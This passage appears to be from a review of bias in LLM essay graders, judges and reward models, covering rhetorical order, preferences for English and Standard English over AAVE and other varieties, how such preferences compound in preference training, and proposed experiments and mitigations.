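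The critics of Kaplan's diagrams have the better case, and Connor's version is a reasonable response to their criticism. But we can test LLM graders without settling how much of the difference is cultural. If a grader takes half a point off for stating the claim late, everyone who writes that way loses half a point, including Americans. Culture and schooling affect how many people in each group are likely to write that way.

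The objections limit what researchers can learn from group averages. If one Japanese student in five delays the claim, a half-point penalty for doing so would lower the Japanese average by only 0.1 points. A larger gap might reflect weak organisation, which a grader can fairly penalise. Telling a grader to expect indirect arguments from Japanese students would encourage the kind of stereotyping that Tan and colleagues found in feedback. A better test is to change the order of a text and see whether its score changes.

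### One argument in two orders

Here is a short argument in thesis-first order:

> The town should keep the library open until nine. Many students share a bedroom and have no quiet place to study at home. When the library stayed open late for a month last winter, every desk was full by seven. Evening staff would cost £20,000 a year, but the town spends twice that on one night of fireworks.

Moving the first sentence to the end produces a thesis-last version:

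> Many students share a bedroom and have no quiet place to study at home. When the library stayed open late for a month last winter, every desk was full by seven. Evening staff would cost £20,000 a year, but the town spends twice that on one night of fireworks. The town should keep the library open until nine.

The two versions contain the same sentences, so their claims and evidence are the same. Rubrics for argumentative essays often include lines like those below, several of which favour the first version.

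| Rubric line | Thesis-first version | Thesis-last version |
|---|---|---|
| States a clear thesis in the introduction | Meets it | Fails it |
| Opens each paragraph with a topic sentence | Meets it | Fails it, because the paragraph opens with a reason |
| Uses transitions to guide the reader | Barely meets it | Barely meets it |
| Answers a counterargument | Meets it | Meets it, but the objection comes before the proposal |
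| Ends with a clear conclusion | Fails it | Meets it |

Neither version has many transitions, but a line about transitions still indirectly favours the thesis-first version. A writer who has already stated the claim can easily add "There are two reasons for this" and "Some people may object", phrases that sound odd before readers know what the writer is arguing for.

The thesis-last version does better in the last line of the table. A student who learned the standard American essay would avoid the problem by restating the claim at the end. A reader from another tradition might find that repetition unnecessary.

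A small change in a rubric's wording can favor one argument structure over another. "States a clear thesis" treats an essay that opens with its claim the same as one that ends with it, while "states a clear thesis in the introduction" favors the first. *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (Kundu and Barbosa, 2024) reproduces a rubric for American eighth graders' essays that includes "clear main ideas", "a logical sequence of ideas" and "well-defined paragraphs". None of these phrases requires the claim to come first, but the grader still has to decide whether a sequence that ends with the claim is logical, and an LLM's training may influence that decision.

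A third version could leave out the sentence about keeping the library open until nine, and most readers would still understand what the writer wants. This version is closer to what Hinds meant by reader responsibility, but it is a poor test of bias because a grader could fairly say that an argument should state its claim.

Whether it is fair to penalize the thesis-last version depends on what the grade is meant to measure. A course in American academic writing may reasonably require the claim at the start, and Kaplan wanted to teach foreign students a form that American universities would accept. The requirement is harder to justify in a history exam meant to test reasoning. The audience also matters. MacKenzie (2015), in *Rethinking Reader and Writer Responsibility in Academic English*, describes a growing perception that English used as a common language between people with different first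 languages doesn't need to resemble native English.

### How models organise their own arguments

*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compares essays by people and models on the same questions. The human essays were 1,039 short responses from the New York Times series Room for Debate and 448 longer ones from Boston Review, both American publications. Five models (versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Minimax) wrote the other essays. A language model labelled the role of each paragraph, such as thesis, support, rebuttal or proposal.

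The first two rows of the table show what came after a supporting paragraph. The other two show how often a pattern occurred per 100 three-paragraph sequences.

| Pattern | New York Times, people | New York Times, models | Boston Review, people | Boston Review, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support, then more support | 50.5% | 36.0% | 54.5% | 29.7% |
| Support, then proposal | 12.3% | 29.4% | 7.2% | 17.7% |
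| Thesis, support, rebuttal | 2.3 | 6.3 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Thesis, support, proposal | 1.6 | 5.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

In both publications, the models used the compact thesis-support-rebuttal sequence about three times as often as people did, but that doesn't make it their usual structure. A six-paragraph essay contains four three-paragraph sequences, so at the models' rate of 6.3 per 100 sequences, about a quarter of such essays would contain the pattern, compared with about a tenth at the human rate. The thesis-support-proposal sequence was common only in the shorter essays.

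The instructions may have encouraged some of this directness, since Kim and colleagues told the models to engage directly with the issue and asked for about 350 words in the New York Times set. But the structure changed little when they asked for essays that varied as much as possible, including in how the argument flowed. Even then, 89.7% of the models' New York Times paragraphs consisted mainly of claims and reasons, compared with 71.5% of people's. The human writers included more explanation and occasionally told a story.

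Hyland (2026), in *Rethinking AI in writing pedagogy*, reports a similar contrast with less experienced writers. He and Kevin Jiang compared 145 essays by British undergraduates with 145 that ChatGPT wrote on the same topics. ChatGPT relied on transitions such as "moreover" and "in addition", and on announcements such as "this essay will…". The students asked more questions, made more asides and more often rephrased what they had just written.

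In both comparisons, the people were writing for British or American readers. The models followed the convention more strictly than the British students and contributors to American publications did, and their writing was closer to what textbooks teach.

A model that writes this way won't necessarily give higher marks to essays that do the same. Someone who always puts the claim first can still recognise a good argument that builds up to one, and a rubric may focus a model on other things. Hyland argues that rubrics that emphasise clarity and coherence reward AI-generated text. That is plausible, but the essay comparisons don't test it, because they measure features of the writing and not the marks it receives.

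### What automated evaluators prefer

Kim and colleagues tested evaluators' preferences on 550 pairs of essays from 140 debates. Each pair had one human essay and one model essay that made the same main argument. The evaluators were three LLM judges and three reward models, which give a text a score that predicts how much people would like it.

The table shows the percentage of debates in which each evaluator favoured the models. The first column of results is for evaluations of whole essays, and the second is for evaluations of only a short statement of the main argument.

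| Evaluator | Whole essay | Main argument only |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (reward model) | 100.0% | 84.3% |
| ArmoRM (reward model) | 100.0% | 77.5% |
| MT-Bench method (LLM judge) | 89.3% | 86.9% |
| WildBench method (LLM judge with a checklist) | 89.5% | – |
| Argument quality (LLM judge rating 15 qualities) | 96.2% | 62.7% |
| Creative-writing reward model | 50.7% | 55.0% |

Every result except the two for the creative-writing model was statistically significant. The other five evaluators strongly preferred essays written by models, which also followed the compact structure more often. But paragraph order can't explain why four of the evaluators preferred the models' statements of the main argument when given only those statements to compare. At least part of the preference must come from something other than structure, such as wording.

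For three of those four evaluators, the preference was clearly stronger for whole essays. Structure might be the reason, but the essays also differed in their supporting arguments. People tended to cite specific cases, such as Hurricane Sandy, while models made more general points and used phrases like "Research indicates". The LLM judge that rated argument quality averaged its 15 ratings into one score, so its result doesn't show whether organisation mattered.

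The creative-writing model, which was trained on people's preferences in creative writing, was an exception and showed no clear preference for either group's essays. The preference for model essays may therefore depend on what an evaluator was trained to favor.

The evaluators preferred essays by models to essays from American publications, so these results aren't direct evidence of bias against other traditions. A Japanese or Egyptian writer whose essays are even less like the models' might do worse, but Kim and colleagues didn't test that.

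All six evaluators also tended to prefer essays whose main argument another writer had also made. Among the human essays, the MT-Bench method favoured the shared argument in 64.3% of debates, and the argument-quality judge did so in 62.0%. This preference concerns content, not structure, and common arguments may sometimes be better. But it could affect students from other cultures if they more often make arguments that few others in the group make.

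### Transitions and essay length

Kundu and Barbosa had two models that are now very old, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, score 1,783 essays in which American eighth graders gave their opinions about computers. They then counted transition words and phrases, such as "however" and "therefore", and calculated how strongly the counts correlated with the scores.

Llama 2 gave somewhat higher scores to essays with more transitions (a correlation of 0.32), as did the two human raters (0.34 and 0.37). The correlation for GPT-3.5 was only 0.05.

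Essay length could explain the link between transitions and scores. Llama 2's scores correlated at 0.66 with the number of words and punctuation marks in an essay, and longer essays have room for more transitions. If the number of transitions correlated at about 0.48 with length, length alone would produce the whole correlation for Llama 2, since 0.66 × 0.48 is about 0.32. The human correlations could arise in the same way.

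Kundu and Barbosa also counted coordinating conjunctions such as "and", "but" and "so". The counts correlated with Llama 2's scores at 0.45 and with human scores at about 0.50. Kaplan had described heavy use of these words as typical of Arabic speakers and said that English readers associate mature style with subordination instead. The results give no sign that graders penalised these conjunctions, but longer essays also contain more of them.

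### Criteria for Chinese essays

If a rubric can favour one tradition, a possible response is to write a rubric for another. In *ESSAYBENCH*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) developed separate criteria for argumentative, narrative, descriptive and expository essays in Chinese. They argue that general criteria such as fluency and coherence miss what matters in each genre.

For argumentative essays, an LLM judge rates six traits: argument, evidence, methods of argumentation, logical development, expression and conclusion. It answers several questions about each trait on a scale from 1 to 10. A trait's weight triples with each step up the hierarchy from basic to advanced traits. If organisation is among the advanced traits, this weighting would also triple the effect of any preference for a particular order.

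Gao and colleagues tested the criteria on essays that seven models wrote for each of 80 tasks. Three annotators with backgrounds in Chinese linguistics compared every pair of essays on the same task, making 5,040 judgments in total. The table shows how closely each LLM judge's ranking matched the human ranking for argumentative essays, where a rank correlation of 1 is a perfect match.

| LLM judge | General criteria | Genre criteria, equal weights | Genre criteria, weighted |
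|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.744 | 0.701 | 0.670 |
| GPT-4o | 0.587 | 0.747 | 0.754 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.745 | 0.789 | 0.795 |

On the 20 argumentative tasks, the new criteria helped GPT-4o a lot and DeepSeek-R1 a little, but made DeepSeek-V3 worse. With so few tasks, the smaller differences could easily be chance. The criteria were more clearly useful for descriptive essays, where all three judges improved. Gao and colleagues suggest that general criteria already work well for genres that depend on logical structure.

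The study doesn't compare Chinese and Anglo-American standards. The general criteria come from another benchmark for Chinese, and the new ones draw partly on the Chinese high school curriculum and partly on rubrics for two collections of English essays, including the TOEFL collection that Gayed used. Models also wrote all the essays, so the results are little evidence of how a judge would treat a Chinese student who delays the claim. They show that changing the criteria can bring an LLM judge closer to expert readers or move it further away, depending on the model.

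### An experiment that changes only the order

None of these studies moved an essay's thesis while keeping everything else the same. Kaplan described a classroom exercise that comes close. He gave students the scrambled sentences of a paragraph, asked them to put them in a normal order, and found that the results often revealed the variety of views or cultures in the class. Researchers could test graders similarly by having them score the same sentences in different orders.

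The researchers would start with about 125 short argumentative essays, half written thesis-first and half thesis-last. The writers should come from several countries, and an editor should correct the English so that errors don't affect the result. The researchers would then make a second version of each essay by moving the thesis and adjusting only the connecting words. They need both kinds of original because a text often reads best in the order its writer chose, so if every original were thesis-first, the thesis-last versions might score lower simply because they had been rearranged.

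Both versions would need a proper opening and ending. In the library example, the thesis-first version stops abruptly. A neutral first sentence, such as "The library closes at five", and a neutral last sentence would fix this without repeating the claim. Independent readers would then list the claims and evidence in each version, and the researchers would drop any pair whose lists didn't match.

The human raters should include experienced teachers from, for example, the United States, Japan, China and Egypt. Each would see only one version of an essay. Teachers within a country would probably disagree, which would be useful evidence about how far these preferences are cultural.

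The teachers and the LLM graders would use three rubrics. The first would cover only the quality of the reasoning and evidence, the second would require a clear thesis anywhere in the essay, and the third would require it in the introduction. For each rubric, the researchers would calculate each grader's order effect, the standardised mean difference (SMD) between its scores for the thesis-first and thesis-last versions. The effect would be positive if the thesis-first versions scored higher. A grader's overall severity or simple score compression would not change it.

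If the difference between the two versions' scores has a standard deviation of 0.8 points, 125 essays would give an 80% chance of detecting an average penalty of 0.2 points. Comparing groups of teachers would require more essays or more teachers.

The reasoning-only rubric is the clearest test. If an LLM grader shows a positive order effect under that rubric and the teachers from all four countries don't, the grader has a scoring bias. If the American teachers share the effect and the others don't, the model is reproducing an Anglo-American preference. If all four groups share it, stating the claim first may make an argument easier to follow, although the teachers might still be rewarding clarity when they should judge only the reasoning. An effect that appears only with the third rubric comes from that rubric's wording, and the school could remove it by changing one line.

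Other features are harder to isolate. Adding the parallel restatements that Kaplan associated with Arabic makes an essay longer, so the comparison version would need extra text of the same length. Replacing "every desk was full by seven" with a story about a student who had to sit on the stairs changes the evidence, so the researchers would first need readers from several traditions to agree that the two support the claim equally well, and those readers may not agree.

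## Bias in judges that evaluate and train other models

A biased LLM grader harms the students whose work it marks, but a biased LLM judge can affect many more people because developers use judges to decide which models are best and what new models should learn to write.

### From a comparison to a ranking or a trained model

Suppose someone asks two chatbots how to get a coffee stain out of a shirt. Both give the same correct advice, one in Standard English and the other in Nigerian English. A program shows an LLM judge the question and both replies and asks which reply is better. The judge answers "1" or "2", and the program records a win for that reply. Careful evaluators ask twice, swapping the order of the replies, because judges tend to favour the reply in a particular position.

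A benchmark combines many of these results into a ranking of models. Developers can also use the results to train a model. Each training item contains a question, the winning reply and the losing reply, and training makes the model more likely to write replies like the winning one.

Developers can also use a reward model, which takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single score for a quality such as helpfulness or safety. A reward model learns from pairs of replies in which people, typically crowd workers, have marked the one they prefer (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025, *Rejected Dialects*). In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model to write replies that score higher. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the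 pairs themselves.

A reward model's preference for Standard English could come from the crowd workers whose choices it was trained on or from its earlier training. Either way, it affects the score. A developer can tell an LLM judge to ignore dialect, but a reward model usually receives only the prompt and the reply.

### How a small preference adds up

A simple model of these choices treats the preference as a bonus added to the difference in quality:

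log-odds that A beats B = (quality of A − quality of B) + style bonus

The bonus is positive if only A is in the favoured style, negative if only B is, and zero if both are in the same style. The numbers in the rest of this calculation are illustrative. If the replies are equally good and the bonus is 0.4, the odds of A winning are e^0.4, or about 1.5 to 1, so A wins about 60% of the time.

Some rankings express results in Elo points, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1 of winning a comparison. A log-odds bonus of 0.4 equals 400 × 0.4 / ln 10, or about 70 points, so a model that always writes in the favoured style would rank that far above an equally good model that never does.

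The gap shrinks if the two models usually write alike. If their styles differ on only a quarter of the questions, the favoured model wins about 52.5% of all comparisons, a gap of about 17 points. If every model on a benchmark replies in Standard English, the bonus has no effect on the ranking. The bonus would mainly hurt a developer whose model writes Nigerian English for Nigerian users.

In training, the effect can build up. Suppose a model writes half of its replies in each style. For every question it writes two replies of equal quality, the judge picks one, and the model learns to copy the winners. If a share p of the replies is in the favoured style, the share among the winners is:

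p² + 2p(1 − p) × 0.6

The first term covers pairs in which both replies are in the favoured style, and the second covers mixed pairs, where that style wins 60% of the time. The favoured style's share of replies rises from 50% to 55% after one round of training, 74% after five and 89% after ten. Checking the judge's choices one at a time would reveal no mistakes, because the two replies in each pair are equally good.

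RLHF can amplify a judge's preference for a style even more. It usually includes a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the original model. In the standard mathematical treatment, the best policy under that penalty multiplies the odds of the favoured style by e^(bonus/β), where the bonus is the extra reward that style receives. With a bonus of 0.4 and a β of 0.1, that is e^4, or about 55, so a model that began with even odds would use the favoured style in 98% of its replies. Training may stop well short of this optimum, but a preference that looks harmless in a single comparison can still lead the model to use that style regularly.

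### Judges that favour English answers

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, looked for this kind of preference between languages. They used multiple-choice questions professionally translated into 14 languages, including German, Chinese, Swahili and Yoruba. For each question, they gave a judge the right answer and one wrong answer and told it to choose the better one regardless of language. The seven judges included GPT-5.1, Llama 3.3 70B and two versions of Prometheus, a model built for judging.

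In the most relevant test, the judge chose between an English answer and one in another language, and the right answer was sometimes the English one and sometimes the other. Because the two answers were never equally good, Zhou and colleagues had to infer the judge's preference from its accuracy. A judge with no preference should be equally accurate whichever language the right answer is in. If it is more accurate when the right answer is in English, it is choosing English too often.

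The choice model can convert such a gap into a bonus for English. Suppose, again for illustration, that a judge is right 90% of the time when the English answer is correct and 70% of the time when the answer in the other language is correct. The log-odds are 2.20 and 0.85. The difference in quality is their average, 1.52, and the English bonus is half the gap between them, 0.67. With that bonus, an English answer would win about 66% of comparisons with an equally good answer in the other language.

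When the question was in English, most of the judges favoured English answers over answers in most other languages. Results varied more when the question was in the same language as the non-English answer. Aya-Expanse, a model designed for multilingual use, still favoured English almost every time, while the multilingual version of Prometheus almost always favoured the language of the question. Other judges favoured English over some languages but not others.

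Poor comprehension could produce the same pattern. A judge that reads Yoruba badly may fail to recognise a correct Yoruba answer and choose a wrong English answer that sounds plausible. Zhou and colleagues also had judges compare right and wrong answers in the same language, and two of the judges did little better than chance in Yoruba and Swahili. A developer who ranks models gets the same result whether the judge prefers English or can't read the other language, but the solution may differ, because an instruction to ignore language won't help a judge understand Yoruba.

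In the same-language comparisons, the gap between English and other languages was smallest in mathematics and engineering, and largest in subjects such as psychology and business. Jadhav and colleagues found a similar pattern in student work, with much larger style penalties in essays than in mathematics.

These results are evidence that judges can favour English over other languages, but they don't show that judges favour Standard English over other varieties of English. A judge that handles Yoruba badly may still handle Nigerian English well.

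### Is it only familiarity?

Language models have seen far more English than Yoruba, so they find English text easier to predict. Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a particular model:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model. If the model gives every token (a word or part of a word) a one-in-ten chance, the perplexity is 10. Earlier research had found that judges favour text with low perplexity, so Zhou and colleagues tested whether this familiarity effect alone explained the preference for English.

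Measuring perplexity fairly took some care, because a model may find a correct answer surprising only because of how it is phrased. Zhou and colleagues had each judge answer the question itself, then used GPT-4.1 to put the right and wrong answers into the judge's own phrasing. They measured perplexity only over the words that carried the answer. Then they fitted two regressions to the judge's preferences:

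preference = c + d × perplexity difference

preference = c + d × perplexity difference + a term for each language

The perplexity difference is on a logarithmic scale. Adding the language terms in the second regression improved the predictions, so familiarity doesn't explain the whole preference. For the multilingual Prometheus judge, the improvement was largest for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba, and much smaller for Chinese. The correlation between preference and perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity alone accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. At the same perplexity difference, the judge was also more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one.

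Familiarity therefore seems to explain only part of the preference, though its role is probably larger than the test shows. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their perplexity measure is noisy and that they couldn't check all of GPT-4.1's rewrites by hand. Noise makes perplexity look less important and language more important. If the rewrites were worst in Yoruba, some of the extra effect for Yoruba could come from measurement error.

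Language models predict text in Standard English better than text in other varieties of English. In *The Dialect Tax*, nine models predicted reasoning problems in African American Vernacular English less well than the same problems in Standard English. The average gap in log perplexity was 0.56, which corresponds to about 75% higher perplexity. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* found the largest increases in perplexity for Singaporean English. A judge that favours predictable text would tend to favour Standard English even if it had learned nothing negative about other varieties.

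But models don't always choose the more predictable text. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) gave six models a passage in AAVE and two ways to continue it, one in AAVE and one in Standard English. The Standard English continuation was more predictable for every model. When asked to choose, Phi-4 picked Standard English 59.9% of the time, close to the 60% in the example above, while Gemma-3 picked AAVE 63.4% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 was near 50%. The task was to continue a text, not to judge which reply was better, but it shows that two models can make opposite choices even when the same text is more predictable for both.

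### Standard English and AAVE side by side

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, tested whether models show more bias when they compare two texts than when they rate each alone. They used 2,019 tweets in AAVE, each with a Standard English version that crowd workers had written to express the same intent. They had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and an OpenAI model they call GPT-4.0-mini rate both versions from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, politeness, laziness and incoherence, first separately and then in pairs.

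When the models rated tweets separately, they gave the Standard English versions higher scores for positive traits and lower scores for negative ones. The effect was among the largest for articulation, at about 0.59 to 0.69 in all three models, and smallest for determination, at under 0.2. Like Jadhav and colleagues' effect size, these figures measure how consistent the gap was, not its size in points.

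Side-by-side comparison widened most of the gaps. DeepSeek-V3's effect sizes rose by 52% on average, and every trait except determination now showed a clear difference. Kondapally and colleagues suggest that seeing both versions together makes small differences more noticeable. Rounding to a five-point scale may also hide small preferences when a model rates the tweets separately.

Side-by-side comparison didn't consistently amplify the bias in other versions of Llama. They leaned in the same direction as Llama 3.1 8B, but their side-by-side effects were smaller. Naming the dialects in the prompt increased the gaps for DeepSeek-V3 and the OpenAI model in side-by-side comparisons, but it reduced bias in DeepSeek-V3 and Llama when they rated tweets separately.

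The study measures traits attributed to the text, not the quality of an answer. None of the tweets answers a question, so no tweet is more correct or more helpful than its partner. Articulation and incoherence are close to what a writing grader might assess, but laziness and aggression aren't. The crowd workers may have made the tweets more formal as well as more standard, in which case a higher rating for sophistication could be a reasonable response to formality.

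*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions of Large Language Models* (2026) measures the adjectives that models associate with a speaker, which are even further removed from answer quality. It presents AAVE speakers in everyday roles, such as a neighbour or a roommate. Nine of the ten models showed elevated negative associations with AAVE in the neighbour scenario, and all ten did in the roommate scenario. The models came from several parts of the world, so choosing one from outside the United States does not protect against this bias.

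A judge that rates a writer as less intelligent might also rate the writer's answer lower, but neither study tests this. Ratings of single texts can understate a bias that appears when the judge compares two texts, so a developer who uses a judge to compare replies should test it on pairs too.

### Reward models and AAVE

Mire and colleagues came closer to testing answer quality. They tested 17 reward models on a benchmark in which each prompt comes with a better and a worse reply. They removed the programming tasks, because translating the keywords would break the code, and kept the remaining 1,843 items. A program then converted the prompts and replies into AAVE, using ten rules for grammar and ten for pronunciation-based spelling. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

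Mire and colleagues also used 2,365 human-written AAVE texts, each paired with a Standard English version. Most of the AAVE texts were the tweets that Kondapally and colleagues later used. The table gives the main results.

| Comparison | Result for the 17 reward models |
|---|---|
| Reply in Standard English or machine-translated AAVE | All preferred Standard English (effect sizes 0.44 to 1.03) |
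| The same comparison, after a prompt in AAVE | All preferred Standard English (0.34 to 0.85) |
| Human-written text in Standard English or AAVE | 6 preferred Standard English, 9 preferred AAVE, 2 showed no significant preference |
| Better or worse reply, with everything in AAVE | Accuracy 1 to 7 points lower than in Standard English |

The second row is closest to training, where a reward model scores two replies to the same prompt. If the effect sizes are average differences divided by the standard deviation of the differences, and the differences follow a bell curve, the Standard English reply would score higher in 63% to 80% of pairs. In the choice model, that is a bonus of about 0.5 to 1.4, larger than the illustrative 0.4.

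For 13 of the 17 reward models, the preference for answers in Standard English was slightly weaker when the prompt was in AAVE than when it was in Standard English, but it never disappeared. A chatbot trained with these reward models would therefore learn to answer in Standard English whichever variety the user writes in.

These tests measure answer quality in the sense that matters for training, because the score is supposed to represent how good a reply is and the two replies should say the same thing. The main doubt is whether the translations sound natural. AAVE speakers had found at least 91.4% of the changes acceptable for each grammar rule they checked. Students who spoke AAVE had given the spelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness, and they were rating social media posts. Few people would write a formal chatbot answer with AAVE grammar and phonetic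 spelling, so the reward models may have penalised the replies for being odd as well as for their dialect.

The human-written texts avoid that problem, and on those the preference for Standard English largely disappears. But they weren't replies to anything, so Mire and colleagues had to score them with an empty prompt, and it is unclear what a reward model's score means for a tweet that doesn't answer a question. The preference is therefore clear only for artificial AAVE, with mixed results for natural AAVE. Pairs of chatbot replies written by AAVE speakers would be much better evidence, and Mire and colleagues recommend collecting them.

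Trait ratings are a poor substitute for quality scores, because a text that models stereotype negatively doesn't always get a low reward. In the study by Kondapally and colleagues, models rated the AAVE versions of the tweets as less articulate and less intelligent. But on a set made up mostly of the same tweets, more of the reward models preferred AAVE than preferred Standard English. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is loose.

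The last row of the table describes a different problem, because both replies were in AAVE and a preference for Standard English couldn't decide the choice. The reward models were worse at telling good replies from bad ones, by 4 points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One reward model correctly preferred a refusal after the Standard English version of the question about the iPhone PIN, but preferred a reply that gave the PIN as "1234" after the AAVE version.

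*The Dialect Tax* tested ten reward models on reasoning problems, changing the dialect of the question and keeping the answer the same. Eight of the ten gave significantly different scores depending on the dialect, but the direction changed with the task. Pooled across the models, answers to algorithm problems scored higher when the question was in Standard English, while answers to logic and planning problems scored higher when it was in AAVE. All the effects were small (0.25 or less). None of the replies were in AAVE, so the study doesn't show whether reward models penalise such replies. It does suggest that the effect of dialect on scores is hard to predict, and that averaging across tasks could hide most of it.

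None of these studies trained a chatbot with the reward models and then measured the chatbot's English. The calculation above shows how a preference could change a model's style, but the size of this effect in practice is unknown.

### Unreliable judges and biased judges

A judge that often gives inconsistent verdicts is unreliable, but it isn't necessarily biased towards any language. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) gave five models correct answers in up to 20 languages per task and asked whether each answer was correct, or how good it was from 1 to 5. The answers were translations of each other, so the verdicts should have matched. Agreement between languages averaged only about 0.3 on Fleiss' kappa, which, like QWK, corrects for chance.

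That average makes some of the judging look less consistent than it was. On one set of questions, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers but had a kappa of 0.14. When a judge accepts nearly everything, its verdicts in different languages would mostly agree by chance, so kappa can be low even if they rarely differ. These figures imply that two languages received different verdicts on only about 4% of the answers. Llama 3.3 was much less consistent. It accepted 79% of the answers with a kappa of 0.07, which implies different verdicts about 31% of the time.

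*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) tested a small Qwen model as a judge on pairs made up of a good answer and a deliberately damaged copy. When the two answers were swapped, the judge kept the same verdict for 63% of the pairs in English but only 48% in Swahili. Its preference for a particular position was small in both languages, so most of the changed verdicts were closer to random error than to a consistent preference for one position. The test started from only ten answers per language, so the exact figures could easily change.

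The distinction matters because random errors tend to cancel out. If two models are equally good, an unreliable judge will split 10,000 comparisons almost evenly between them, while a judge that gives one of them a bonus of 0.4 will pick it about 6,000 times. Collecting more comparisons makes up for unreliability, but with a biased judge it only makes a developer more confident in the wrong ranking. Unreliability still does harm, because a team building a Swahili chatbot with a less reliable judge would learn less from each comparison than a team building an English one.

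Newer judges that reason before they choose may be more consistent. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that reasoning made judges more robust to every bias it tested, including a preference for longer replies. It didn't test for dialect bias, and a judge that always picked Standard English would be consistent but still biased.

### What if users prefer Standard English?

A developer could defend a reward model that favours Standard English by saying that users favour it too. Reward models are supposed to predict what people like, and many people may not want a chatbot to imitate their dialect.

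There is some evidence for this. Mire and colleagues cite an experiment by Finch and colleagues (2025) in which AAVE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAVE as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used Standard English. In *DialectLLM*, Vicinanza and colleagues (2026) showed pairs of chatbot replies to native speakers of six varieties of English: Australian, Indian, Irish, Nigerian, Philippine and Scottish. One reply used the grammar that speakers of the variety use. The other kept only the dialect features that linguists from the same country considered suitable for a chatbot, which sometimes meant dropping 90% of them. On average, the speakers preferred the reply with fewer dialect features in 80.65% of pairs and the one with more in 4.23%.

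The preferred replies still kept local words and spellings, such as "hot press" for a linen closet in Ireland, so they weren't in Standard American English. The speakers objected to informal or exaggerated grammar that a program had produced, so they may have disliked a bad imitation more than the dialect itself. Irish speakers preferred the reply with fewer dialect features in 99% of pairs, but Indian speakers did so in only 53%. Oh and colleagues therefore support a chatbot that writes "organise" to an Irish user and avoids "youse", rather than one that answers everybody in American English.

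If users of a variety prefer replies in Standard English, a reward model with the same preference isn't showing scoring bias when it is used to train a chatbot for them. The model is meant to measure what users want, so the style they prefer counts as part of quality. This justifies a bonus for Standard English only up to the size of the users' own. Suppose AAVE speakers choose the Standard English reply 60% of the time when two replies say the same thing, and a reward model chooses it 80% of the time. In log-odds, the users' bonus is 0.4 and the reward model's is 1.4, so the model's bonus is 1.0 larger than the users' preference justifies. Researchers could measure this excess by showing the same pairs to the reward model and to speakers of the variety.

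Training a model on users' average preference also overlooks the people who don't share it. If four users in five want Standard English, a chatbot trained on all their choices may learn to use it with the fifth user as well. Letting users choose would serve both groups, but only if the model can write well in the other variety, and it may not learn to if training keeps rejecting that variety.

Users' preferences about style can't justify a judge's mistakes. People who ask questions in AAVE don't want a chatbot to be more willing to reveal somebody's PIN, and people who ask in Yoruba don't benefit when a judge prefers a wrong answer in English.

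The defence also does not extend to marking students. An AAVE speaker may want a chatbot to explain algebra in Standard English and still expect full marks for explaining it correctly in AAVE. A reward model trained on chatbot preferences has learned what people like to read from an assistant. If a school uses it to score answers in mathematics or history, its bonus for Standard English penalises students who write in another variety.

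## Attempts to reduce the bias

Trying a remedy can also help show what causes the bias. If a grader is biased because it learned from too few essays by English learners, adding more should reduce the bias. If the bias remains, the cause may be something else, such as the human scores or the model's general training. The easiest remedy, telling the model to ignore dialect or style, has had mixed results, so researchers have also looked at changing the training data, the scores, the rubric and the text.

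### Balancing the training data

In *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a grader becomes biased when English learners are a minority in its training data. They fine-tuned BERT on middle school students' written answers to 21 science questions. BERT sorts answers into score levels and doesn't generate text or follow a rubric in a prompt, so the results may not apply to LLM graders.

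For each question, Guo and colleagues trained BERT separately on four sets of answers: English learners' only, other students' only, a mixture in realistic proportions, and a mixture with equal numbers from each group. They kept the sets the same size so that the amount of data couldn't explain differences in the results. They checked each model's accuracy and whether the gap between the two groups' average scores was larger or smaller than in the human scores.

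Guo and colleagues studied questions with about 30,000, 1,000 or 200 answers by English learners. With 30,000 or 1,000 answers, they found no significant bias and no significant change in the gap, so there was no bias for balancing the training data to correct. Being a minority in the training data is evidently not enough to cause a large bias.

With only 200 answers, balancing the training data did make a difference, but the balanced model's gap between the groups was 0.37, about a quarter smaller than the human gap of 0.49. If the human scores were right, the balanced model scored English learners too high, other students too low, or both. Balance may not be the whole reason for the smaller gap, because a model with so little training data also makes more mistakes, which tend to pull the groups' averages together. The result is also uncertain because this group had few questions, either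 six or ten (the abstract and the methods section give different numbers).

Gayed's check on a fine-tuned LLM supports the same conclusion, since the number of training essays per first language didn't explain the offsets.

### Adding strong answers by English learners

The number of good answers by English learners in the training data may matter more than the total number of their answers. In *BRIDGE the Gap*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied California Science Test data in which typically under 4% of English learners' answers to a question received the top score. A model trained on very few top-scoring answers in learner English may treat learner English as a sign of a weak answer.

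To recreate this shortage, Wang and colleagues trained BERT on about 1,400 answers to each of five questions. Human raters gave the top score to other students more often than to English learners, and the model widened that difference by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite the scientific content of another student's top answer in the style of a real English learner's answer. A second model removed rewrites that didn't look like student writing. For each question, they added 20 of the remaining answers to the training data. They compared this with adding 20 real top answers by English learners, 20 copies of such answers already in the data, or 20 paraphrases of the answers already there. The table shows how many percentage points the trained model added to the human difference, averaged over ten training runs.

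| Question | Nothing added | Real answers | Copies | Paraphrases | Rewritten answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
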